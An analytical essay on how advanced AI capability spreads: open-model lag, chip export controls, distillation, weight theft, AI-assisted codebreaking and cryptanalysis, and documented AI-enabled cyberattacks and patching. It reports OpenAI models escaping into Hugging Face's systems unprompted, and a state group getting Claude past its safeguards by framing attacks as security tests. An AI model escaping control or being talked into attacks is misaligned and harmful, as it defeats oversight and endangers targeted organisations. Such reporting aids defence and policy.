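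A model can also do more when its user can pay for more computation. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3-Codex, when limited to two million tokens, could complete hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it could complete tasks that take a person 10.5 hours. Two people with the same weights may therefore have very different capabilities, and a country short of chips can't use a downloaded model as intensively as a country with plenty.

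### Models that companies have not released

All these measurements leave out models that only their developers can test. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. The employees are well placed to know, but without test results "far more powerful" can't be converted into a lead in months.

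If a laboratory uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release, the public lag is four months but the laboratory's staff have had a ten-month lead. Holding models back can also make followers appear to catch up. When the leaders stop releasing their best models, open models keep improving while the best public models stay the same, so the measured lag shrinks even though the real lag is growing.

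Followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about 11 days before its weights were due to be released, and must have had the model for some time before that. So the gap between laboratories' best internal models could be longer or shorter than the public lag. The public lag matters more to a hospital worried about criminals, who are unlikely to have a laboratory's internal model unless they steal it. Internal models matter more to a rival government, or to anyone worried that a company's leaders might misuse exclusive access.

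### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag could also grow if AI does more of the leaders' research, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in a 2023 footnote. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

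When progress speeds up, the same lag in months leaves followers further behind in capability. By Mozilla's figures, open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, which meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time for task length halved to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks three times as long.

METR's estimate concerns one company and doesn't show that the lead will last. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leaders, though not the leaders' internal ones. If the lead were lasting, the followers' lag would probably grow over several generations of models, especially on private tests. The public evidence doesn't yet show this consistently. The lag on those 17 benchmarks grew after R1, but AISI found a narrower lag in hacking. Moonshot's lag at release also fell, from 95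 days with Kimi K3 in July to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

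## Whether governments can slow the spread

Followers trail the leading models by months, and some governments want to widen that gap. They can restrict the chips used to train and run a model, stop rivals from distilling it, help protect its weights, or control who may publish them. These measures hold back different people. A shortage of chips can slow a Chinese laboratory, but it makes little difference to a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

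### Licensed and smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the policy several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for these chips. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on China. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, but now considers applications case by case. Under the new policy, a seller may ship China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

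Few chips followed at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Part of the delay came from Beijing, which required its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped the shipments after selling $2.4 billion worth. China's shortage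 of American chips is therefore partly its own government's choice, and Chinese chipmakers have gained customers from it.

Many more chips seem to have arrived without permission. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

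Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports with China. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, over four times what Nvidia sold under licence.

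The evidence is indirect, and some of those servers may have been legal. SemiAnalysis, which made the estimate, also sells more detailed versions of the data. But American officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

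### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting access to chips in other countries. American rules required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian firm could buy the chips and rent them out. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that huge Malaysian data centres had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the American government had mostly chosen to allow this.

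American policy changed on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions.

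The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 chips with the same rating as the H200, so the rule would apply to a training run about a third that size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing the work among connected sites. But a company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, which would work well for running many copies of a finished model, though poorly for training one large model.

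The rule affected business immediately. By the firm's count, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud deals by early December. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run their finished models overseas. Nanos and colleagues also note that the rule leaves a gap, because a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened retaliation, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

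Nobody has measured how far all this sets Chinese developers back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit China's compute but argues that Chinese laboratories adapt by making their algorithms more efficient. As a rough estimate, if the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, halving a follower's compute delays it by about seven and a half months. But Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5 in about a quarter of the time predicted from its compute, and on that basis the delay would be about two months. Chinese companies still clearly feel the shortage, since they pay smugglers for chips and rent compute in Malaysia rather than rely only on the chips they have at home.

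### How much distillation explains

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, which spread the queries over many accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic closed. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month.

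American officials then considered punishing the developers. Tech Policy Press reports that people in the administration suggested it would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, the proposal that prompted the open-weights letter in July. Such a restriction might discourage the next attempt, but it would not take back what a developer had already collected. Laboratories can act earlier themselves by closing accounts, checking customers' identities and limiting how much of its reasoning a model displays, though each of these measures makes the product worse for honest customers.

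How much difference success would make depends on why followers are so close. Amodei attributes much of their progress to distillation, while Chatham House emphasises efficiency. Anthropic's own figures don't settle the question. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, yet it was Moonshot's model that alarmed investors in July. This suggests that quality doesn't depend only on the volume of copying, but a model may learn more from a few well-chosen exchanges than from millions of routine ones.

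The models' strengths and weaknesses are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. Kimi K3's weakness in hacking fits distillation from Claude, which blocks the most advanced hacking requests, but GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability. Timing is another reason for doubt, because developers can't distil a model until they can use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it equalled, which left Moonshot little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result, although it could have distilled earlier models.

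Distillation probably shortens the lag, but it is probably not the main reason the lag is short. This may become easier to test if American laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves, because followers will then have nothing new to copy. A follower that kept improving at the same rate would show that it had not depended on copying.

### Theft

A thief who steals the weights of an unreleased model skips the lag. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades a laboratory's defences on five levels, according to the attackers they can stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of capable intelligence services, and level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the best of those services.

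When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated criminals but not governments. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought that protection against a superpower was unrealistic. A laboratory can still make theft slower and easier to notice. A thief could copy the compressed weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 in three hours over a fast connection, but would need 13 days if the laboratory capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits a second.

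The known leaks of weights, including the leak of Meta's LLaMA, came from people with legitimate access. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Insiders can also take knowledge that isn't in the weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms. Few cases are public, but that is weak evidence that theft is rare, since a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and would not publish what it took.

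Governments can help developers secure their models without restricting trade or research, by sharing intelligence about attackers and vetting staff on request. But better security protects only models that stay closed, and it can't stop another developer from giving away an equally capable one.

### Why export law struggles with published weights

Under export law, an exporter names a recipient, and officials decide whether that recipient may have the goods. When a developer publishes a model's weights, officials have no particular recipient to check, and everyone who downloads the file can pass it on. For this reason, American export regulations exclude most technology and software that is already public. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them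 at the right chokepoints.

Chips are one such point, and weights that a developer has not yet published are another. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights, and the November rule abolished that category of controls. Access to hosted models is a third possibility. The Commerce Department tried controlling it in June by requiring a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models.

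A government could instead require developers to get permission before publishing. In the United States, this might conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but advises lawmakers to include free-speech protections anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours compulsory safety testing for every model, whatever its origin. Such a requirement would be easier to defend than a ban because it would be based on what a model can do.

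Licensing and testing requirements cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing a model. If only American developers had to hold back, users could easily switch to foreign models. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open models would steer the world towards Chinese ones. An American limit on open release would therefore slow the spread only until developers elsewhere could build similar models.

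### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen regard this as a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

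These proposals are narrower than a general ban, and they address dependence more than spread. A power company has good reason to know who trained the software that runs its network, since a model could contain hidden behaviour that tests miss. But a rule for American contractors would not stop a hospital in Brazil, the Chinese army or a fraudster in Ohio from using the same model.

Brookings compares a wider ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, and expects other countries to retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because customs officers can stop a car at a port, but a company can download a model, retrain it and rename it. A ban would work best on large firms with lawyers and auditors, which are the users least likely to do harm.

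### China's draft controls

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the Chinese government has more power over their release than the US government does. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). The options went as far as a ban on public release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech that month but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the leadership wants both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

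On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

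The simplified licence matters more than the exemption because it would let officials examine a model before its weights are released, when a refusal can still work. How often they would refuse is unknown. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the draft did not end open releases.

The Chinese government has reasons both to keep its country's models open and to close them. Open models win foreign users and influence for China, but they also give American competitors China's best methods for free, and criminals can use the models against Chinese targets as easily as against others. The draft's preference for access through apps and interfaces would let Chinese companies close their models while keeping their foreign customers. If the companies did close them, users abroad would lose their main protection against being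 cut off.

### What dependent countries do

Countries without frontier developers have watched both governments do this. The American government has been offering them help with "sovereign AI" built on American technology. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds this ironic, since many countries want sovereign AI to depend less on the United States. Under the American offer, a partner decides how to configure a system and which rules apply to it, but the chips, models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

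Nearly all governments lack the means to train a frontier model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. At that rate, a budget that just covers a frontier training run today would cover between 8 and 25 percent of one in two years. The European Union plans to spend €30 billion on very large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", but Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, notes that most of the money is missing. Even the full sum would be about 4 percent of what five American technology companies may invest in 2026.

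Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture of cheaper measures. A country can negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, run models on computers within its borders, keep open-weight models in reserve, share facilities with its neighbours and train its own specialists. They think the reserve of open models is more capable than people assume but also more exposed to politics, as China's draft illustrates. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees another drawback. She compares China's free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, because the supplier gains money and influence from everything the customer has to buy to go with the models.

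A country that has stored a copy of an open model keeps it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but the copy falls behind newer models. It also needs chips to run on, and the November rule puts sovereign programmes at a disadvantage in getting them. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil without a licence if it meets the reporting requirements, whereas a local company has to apply for one. Renting from American firms is now the safest way for these countries to get compute quickly, but it leaves them with the dependence they hoped to escape. Some will probably turn to Chinese chips instead when those are good enough.

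### Delay, redirection and failure

Chip controls and the protection of model weights can cause real delay. Chip controls would cause a longer delay if there were less smuggling, but they affect almost entirely states and companies. The November rule starts to apply at about 760 H200s, while sixteen have enough memory to run Kimi K3, so the rule does not stop a small group from renting the chips it needs. Action against distillation may delay developers that rely on copying by some weeks or months, but the evidence is too mixed to support a larger estimate.

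Restrictions on Chinese models in America, or on open release by American developers alone, mostly redirect people to another supplier. The rental rule may similarly move some Chinese training from Malaysia to China, though with fewer or weaker chips. Redirection can still be worthwhile if the aim is to keep untrusted software out of a power station, but it should not count as slowing the spread.

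Controls on model weights fail once the weights are public. The closest alternative is to decide before release whether to publish them, which requires the agreement of every government whose developers could build the model. In practice, this now means at least the United States and China, and each fears that the other would gain from its restraint.

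## What individuals and small groups can do with software and cyberattacks

The importance of individual access to advanced models depends on what it lets one person or a small group do that they could not do before. The best evidence comes from software, because a model can do the whole job on a computer.

### Amateur codebreakers and rebuilt games

In autumn 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and it had not been fully read for 217 years. The model took six hours, and Church had to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that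 he supplied one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs normally done by different specialists.

Other people solved dozens more. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, Germany's Second World War cipher machine. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the model chose the most promising message itself, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, and wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the key.

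Hobbyists were also using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. Its legality is less clear than that of codebreaking. In October, 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site where these hobbyists gathered, was closing because AI had broken the community around the work.

A codebreaking bureau used to supply linguists, mathematicians, machines and a lot of staff time. Church thinks AI mostly brings persistence. Historians could have solved his letter by hand in weeks, but they had more important problems. In his case, the model replaced some expertise as well as labour that nobody wanted to pay for.

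The amateurs still relied on institutions in other ways. An archive had put the letter online, and Tomokiyo checked Church's solution. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, observes that models do best when experts have already identified a problem, the sources are digital and people can clearly prove a solution right or wrong. Ciphers fit this description because a correct key produces readable text, and rebuilding games fits it because a computer can compare the rebuilt program with the original. Many hacking tasks fit it too, since a break-in either works or fails.

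### A weakness in HAWK

Models can also find flaws that specialists have missed. HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, found a much faster attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs.

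HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack easier, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked on the question together. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

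For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were part of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No working system used HAWK, so the discovery put nobody at risk.

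The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The model therefore supplied most of the specialist knowledge. But academic cryptographers had already published the theorem that showed where to look, and Anthropic supplied the money and a model that the public could not use. Few hobbyists could spend $100,000 on one problem, though a start-up or a successful criminal gang could.

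Checking the answer can still require experts. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see that it recovered the key. Criminals attacking a real system can also check whether an attack works by running it.

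### Documented attacks

AI models have quickly become better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks by late 2025, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that this could help attackers in two ways. They may work faster and on a larger scale, or they may gain abilities they lacked. Qi Haotian, responding to Chan, adds that this help has to be measured against the attacker's existing skill. Reports by AI developers, security teams and governments describe both kinds of help.

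Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Claude looked for ways in, helped to steal passwords, chose which files to take and used the victims' financial records to set the ransom, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal chose the business model and gave Claude written instructions. The criminal also ran Claude on a system designed for testing network security, which suggests some previous experience. Claude most clearly increased the scale of the operation, since one person did what would normally take a team.

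Another criminal in the same report, based in Britain, mainly gained skill from using Claude. This person offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the program's most difficult parts without Claude. Buyers still had to get into a victim's network themselves.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported a much broader campaign, in which a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The owners had exposed the firewalls to the internet with weak passwords, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in the firewalls themselves. Amazon rated the attackers' own technical ability as low to medium. AI let them reach many more victims, but Amazon found that they gave up on well-defended targets.

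State-backed groups start with more skill and access than individuals and small groups. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software that used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write some of its commands. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model added very little to what the attackers could do, because any competent programmer could have written the commands and the attackers already had a hijacked email account from which to contact officials.

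In September 2025, Anthropic detected a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The human operators chose the targets, built the system that gave Claude its tasks, approved the most important steps, and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. They also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

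These cases are good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but weaker evidence that it turns novices into experts. They may understate what attackers can do now, since the models involved were far weaker than those of late 2026. The evidence is also skewed towards closed models, because developers can monitor their own customers but not criminals who run open models on rented servers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that models could break into a real technology company. No human attacker was directing them, so the incident doesn't show what an unskilled person could get them to do.

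Closed models also have safeguards that attackers must get around. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. But it still found a weakness in the safeguards of every system it tested.

### Who gains when both sides find more flaws

A model that can find flaws in a program is useful both to those who maintain the program and to those who want to break into it. Whether better models make software safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to carry out a successful attack compared with preventing one. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. But defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

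In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. If both sides search software for flaws only a little, they mostly find different ones, so attackers can exploit most of what they find. Once both search thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly all the flaws that attackers find.

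Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently of each other. If the defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them, the attackers are left with 1,000 × p × (1 − fp) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 40 percent |
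|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 96 |
| 50% | 250 | 400 |
| 90% | 90 | 576 |

If the defenders fix every flaw they find, better searching helps the attackers until both sides find half of the flaws, and then it helps the defenders. If they fix only 40 percent, better searching always helps the attackers. In this example, better searching can help the defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. Finding flaws faster can therefore make a program less safe if the people who maintain it can't fix them quickly enough.

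The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers and AI models add whenever they write code. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first.

Open models make attacks cheap enough for criminals to try on small firms that were never worth an expert's time. A fix may be free to copy, but it protects only the machines where it is installed. A large cloud company can update its servers in days, while a small business may not know which software it runs.

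### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. In early April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

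The first group of partners found an average of 200 serious flaws each. This is strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but it doesn't show that the partners' software became safer by the same amount. *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives no comparable total for flaws fixed, and Anthropic describes checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Many partners use the model to write patches or check new code before release, but someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real and that the patch doesn't break anything else.

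Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage. In terms of the example, Glasswing raised the share of flaws that defenders found but not the share that attackers found, because access was restricted. But the programme had about 200 members, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The company also released Claude Security, which lets other customers search their code for flaws with its public models. It kept Mythos Preview restricted because neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

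### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw in widely used software can show whether fixes reach people outside such a programme. PHP, a free programming language, runs on about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one PHP flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, all with drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

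The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Calif emailed the foundation to ask for an urgent meeting (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The double discovery supports the idea that people with similar tools find the same flaws, so attackers might have found this one too.

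The maintainers took 71 days to release a fix. They gave it to the largest web hosts first, so that many sites would be safe before the flaws became public. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the maintainers published the fix a day early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

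Many people expected a disaster. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

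Four days later, little had changed. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks but found no mass exploitation, because no public method worked reliably on an ordinary server. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. Another security firm withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. A successful attack may still have gone unreported. The security company Trail of Bits had built a much more reliable attack, which it kept private, so a skilled team could develop one.

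Whittaker credits both good coordination and luck. Maintainers can repeat the coordination by giving large hosts an early fix, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit. Two weeks after the release, nearly 30 million servers had still not received the update, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Another PHP flaw had become public two days after the October fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that the maintainers were only preparing to release its fix on 19 November, 27 days later.

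Maintainers have severely limited time to handle reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report before reaching a verdict. Between July and mid-October they published 15 flaws, about one a week, and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to publish 200 flaws, the number an average Glasswing partner found in two months. Most of those partners have more engineers than PHP does, but many depend on software that teams like PHP's maintain for free.

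### The preparation period

When access to a strong model is restricted to defenders, they have time to prepare until an equally capable open model is released and attackers can use it too. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The open model GLM-5.3 had one of Mythos Preview's most important abilities after about five months.

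To benefit from the period, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. In the PHP case, the report came 12 days after the audit started, and the fix came 71 days after the report. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 percent were still open after a year.

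Together, the three steps take 138 days to make half of the affected systems safe. Open models have been about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, or roughly 122 to 213 days. With a four-month lag, attackers would get a comparable open model 16 days before half of the systems were safe. With a seven-month lag, half would be safe 75 days before the model arrived, but many of the others would still be exposed.

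Faster fixes would make a large difference. If PHP's maintainers had finished the fix in two weeks instead of 71 days, half of the systems would have been safe after 81 days, well before even the shorter lag ran out. Saving those 57 days would help defenders about as much as two extra months of lag, the lower estimate of what halving a follower's compute would add. Paying more people to maintain important software would also protect it from attackers who use closed models or their own skill, which chip controls would not do.

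The calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that defenders begin searching on the day they get the model and that software maintainers have no backlog. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. People who install updates slowly may therefore be in more danger after the fix is published than before, which is a good reason to give the fix privately to large hosts first. Some equipment, such as an old hospital scanner, may never receive a fix, so its owner has to use the preparation period to disconnect or replace it.

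## Biological weapons, drones and other physical attacks by small groups

A hacker can carry out an entire attack on a computer, but someone planning a physical attack also has to obtain and handle materials. States have laboratories, factories and trained staff for this work, which is one reason the most destructive weapons have mostly belonged to them. AI would give small groups power comparable to that of states only if it made up for their lack of these resources.

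### What a model can supply

An attacker needs intent, knowledge, materials, hands-on skill and organisation. Models help most with knowledge. A model can explain published science and, unlike a manual, answer questions when something goes wrong. A human expert could do this too, but talking to another person could expose the plot, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out. A model can also help a group organise by drafting plans and dividing up the work. Models don't usually supply the intent, though easy access to advice may tempt people to continue when they would otherwise have given up.

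Materials and hands-on skill are harder to replace. Suppliers can still refuse to sell to a model's user, who also has to carry out the laboratory work. Robots may eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that let a robot assemble DNA correctly, but few small groups have such a robot.

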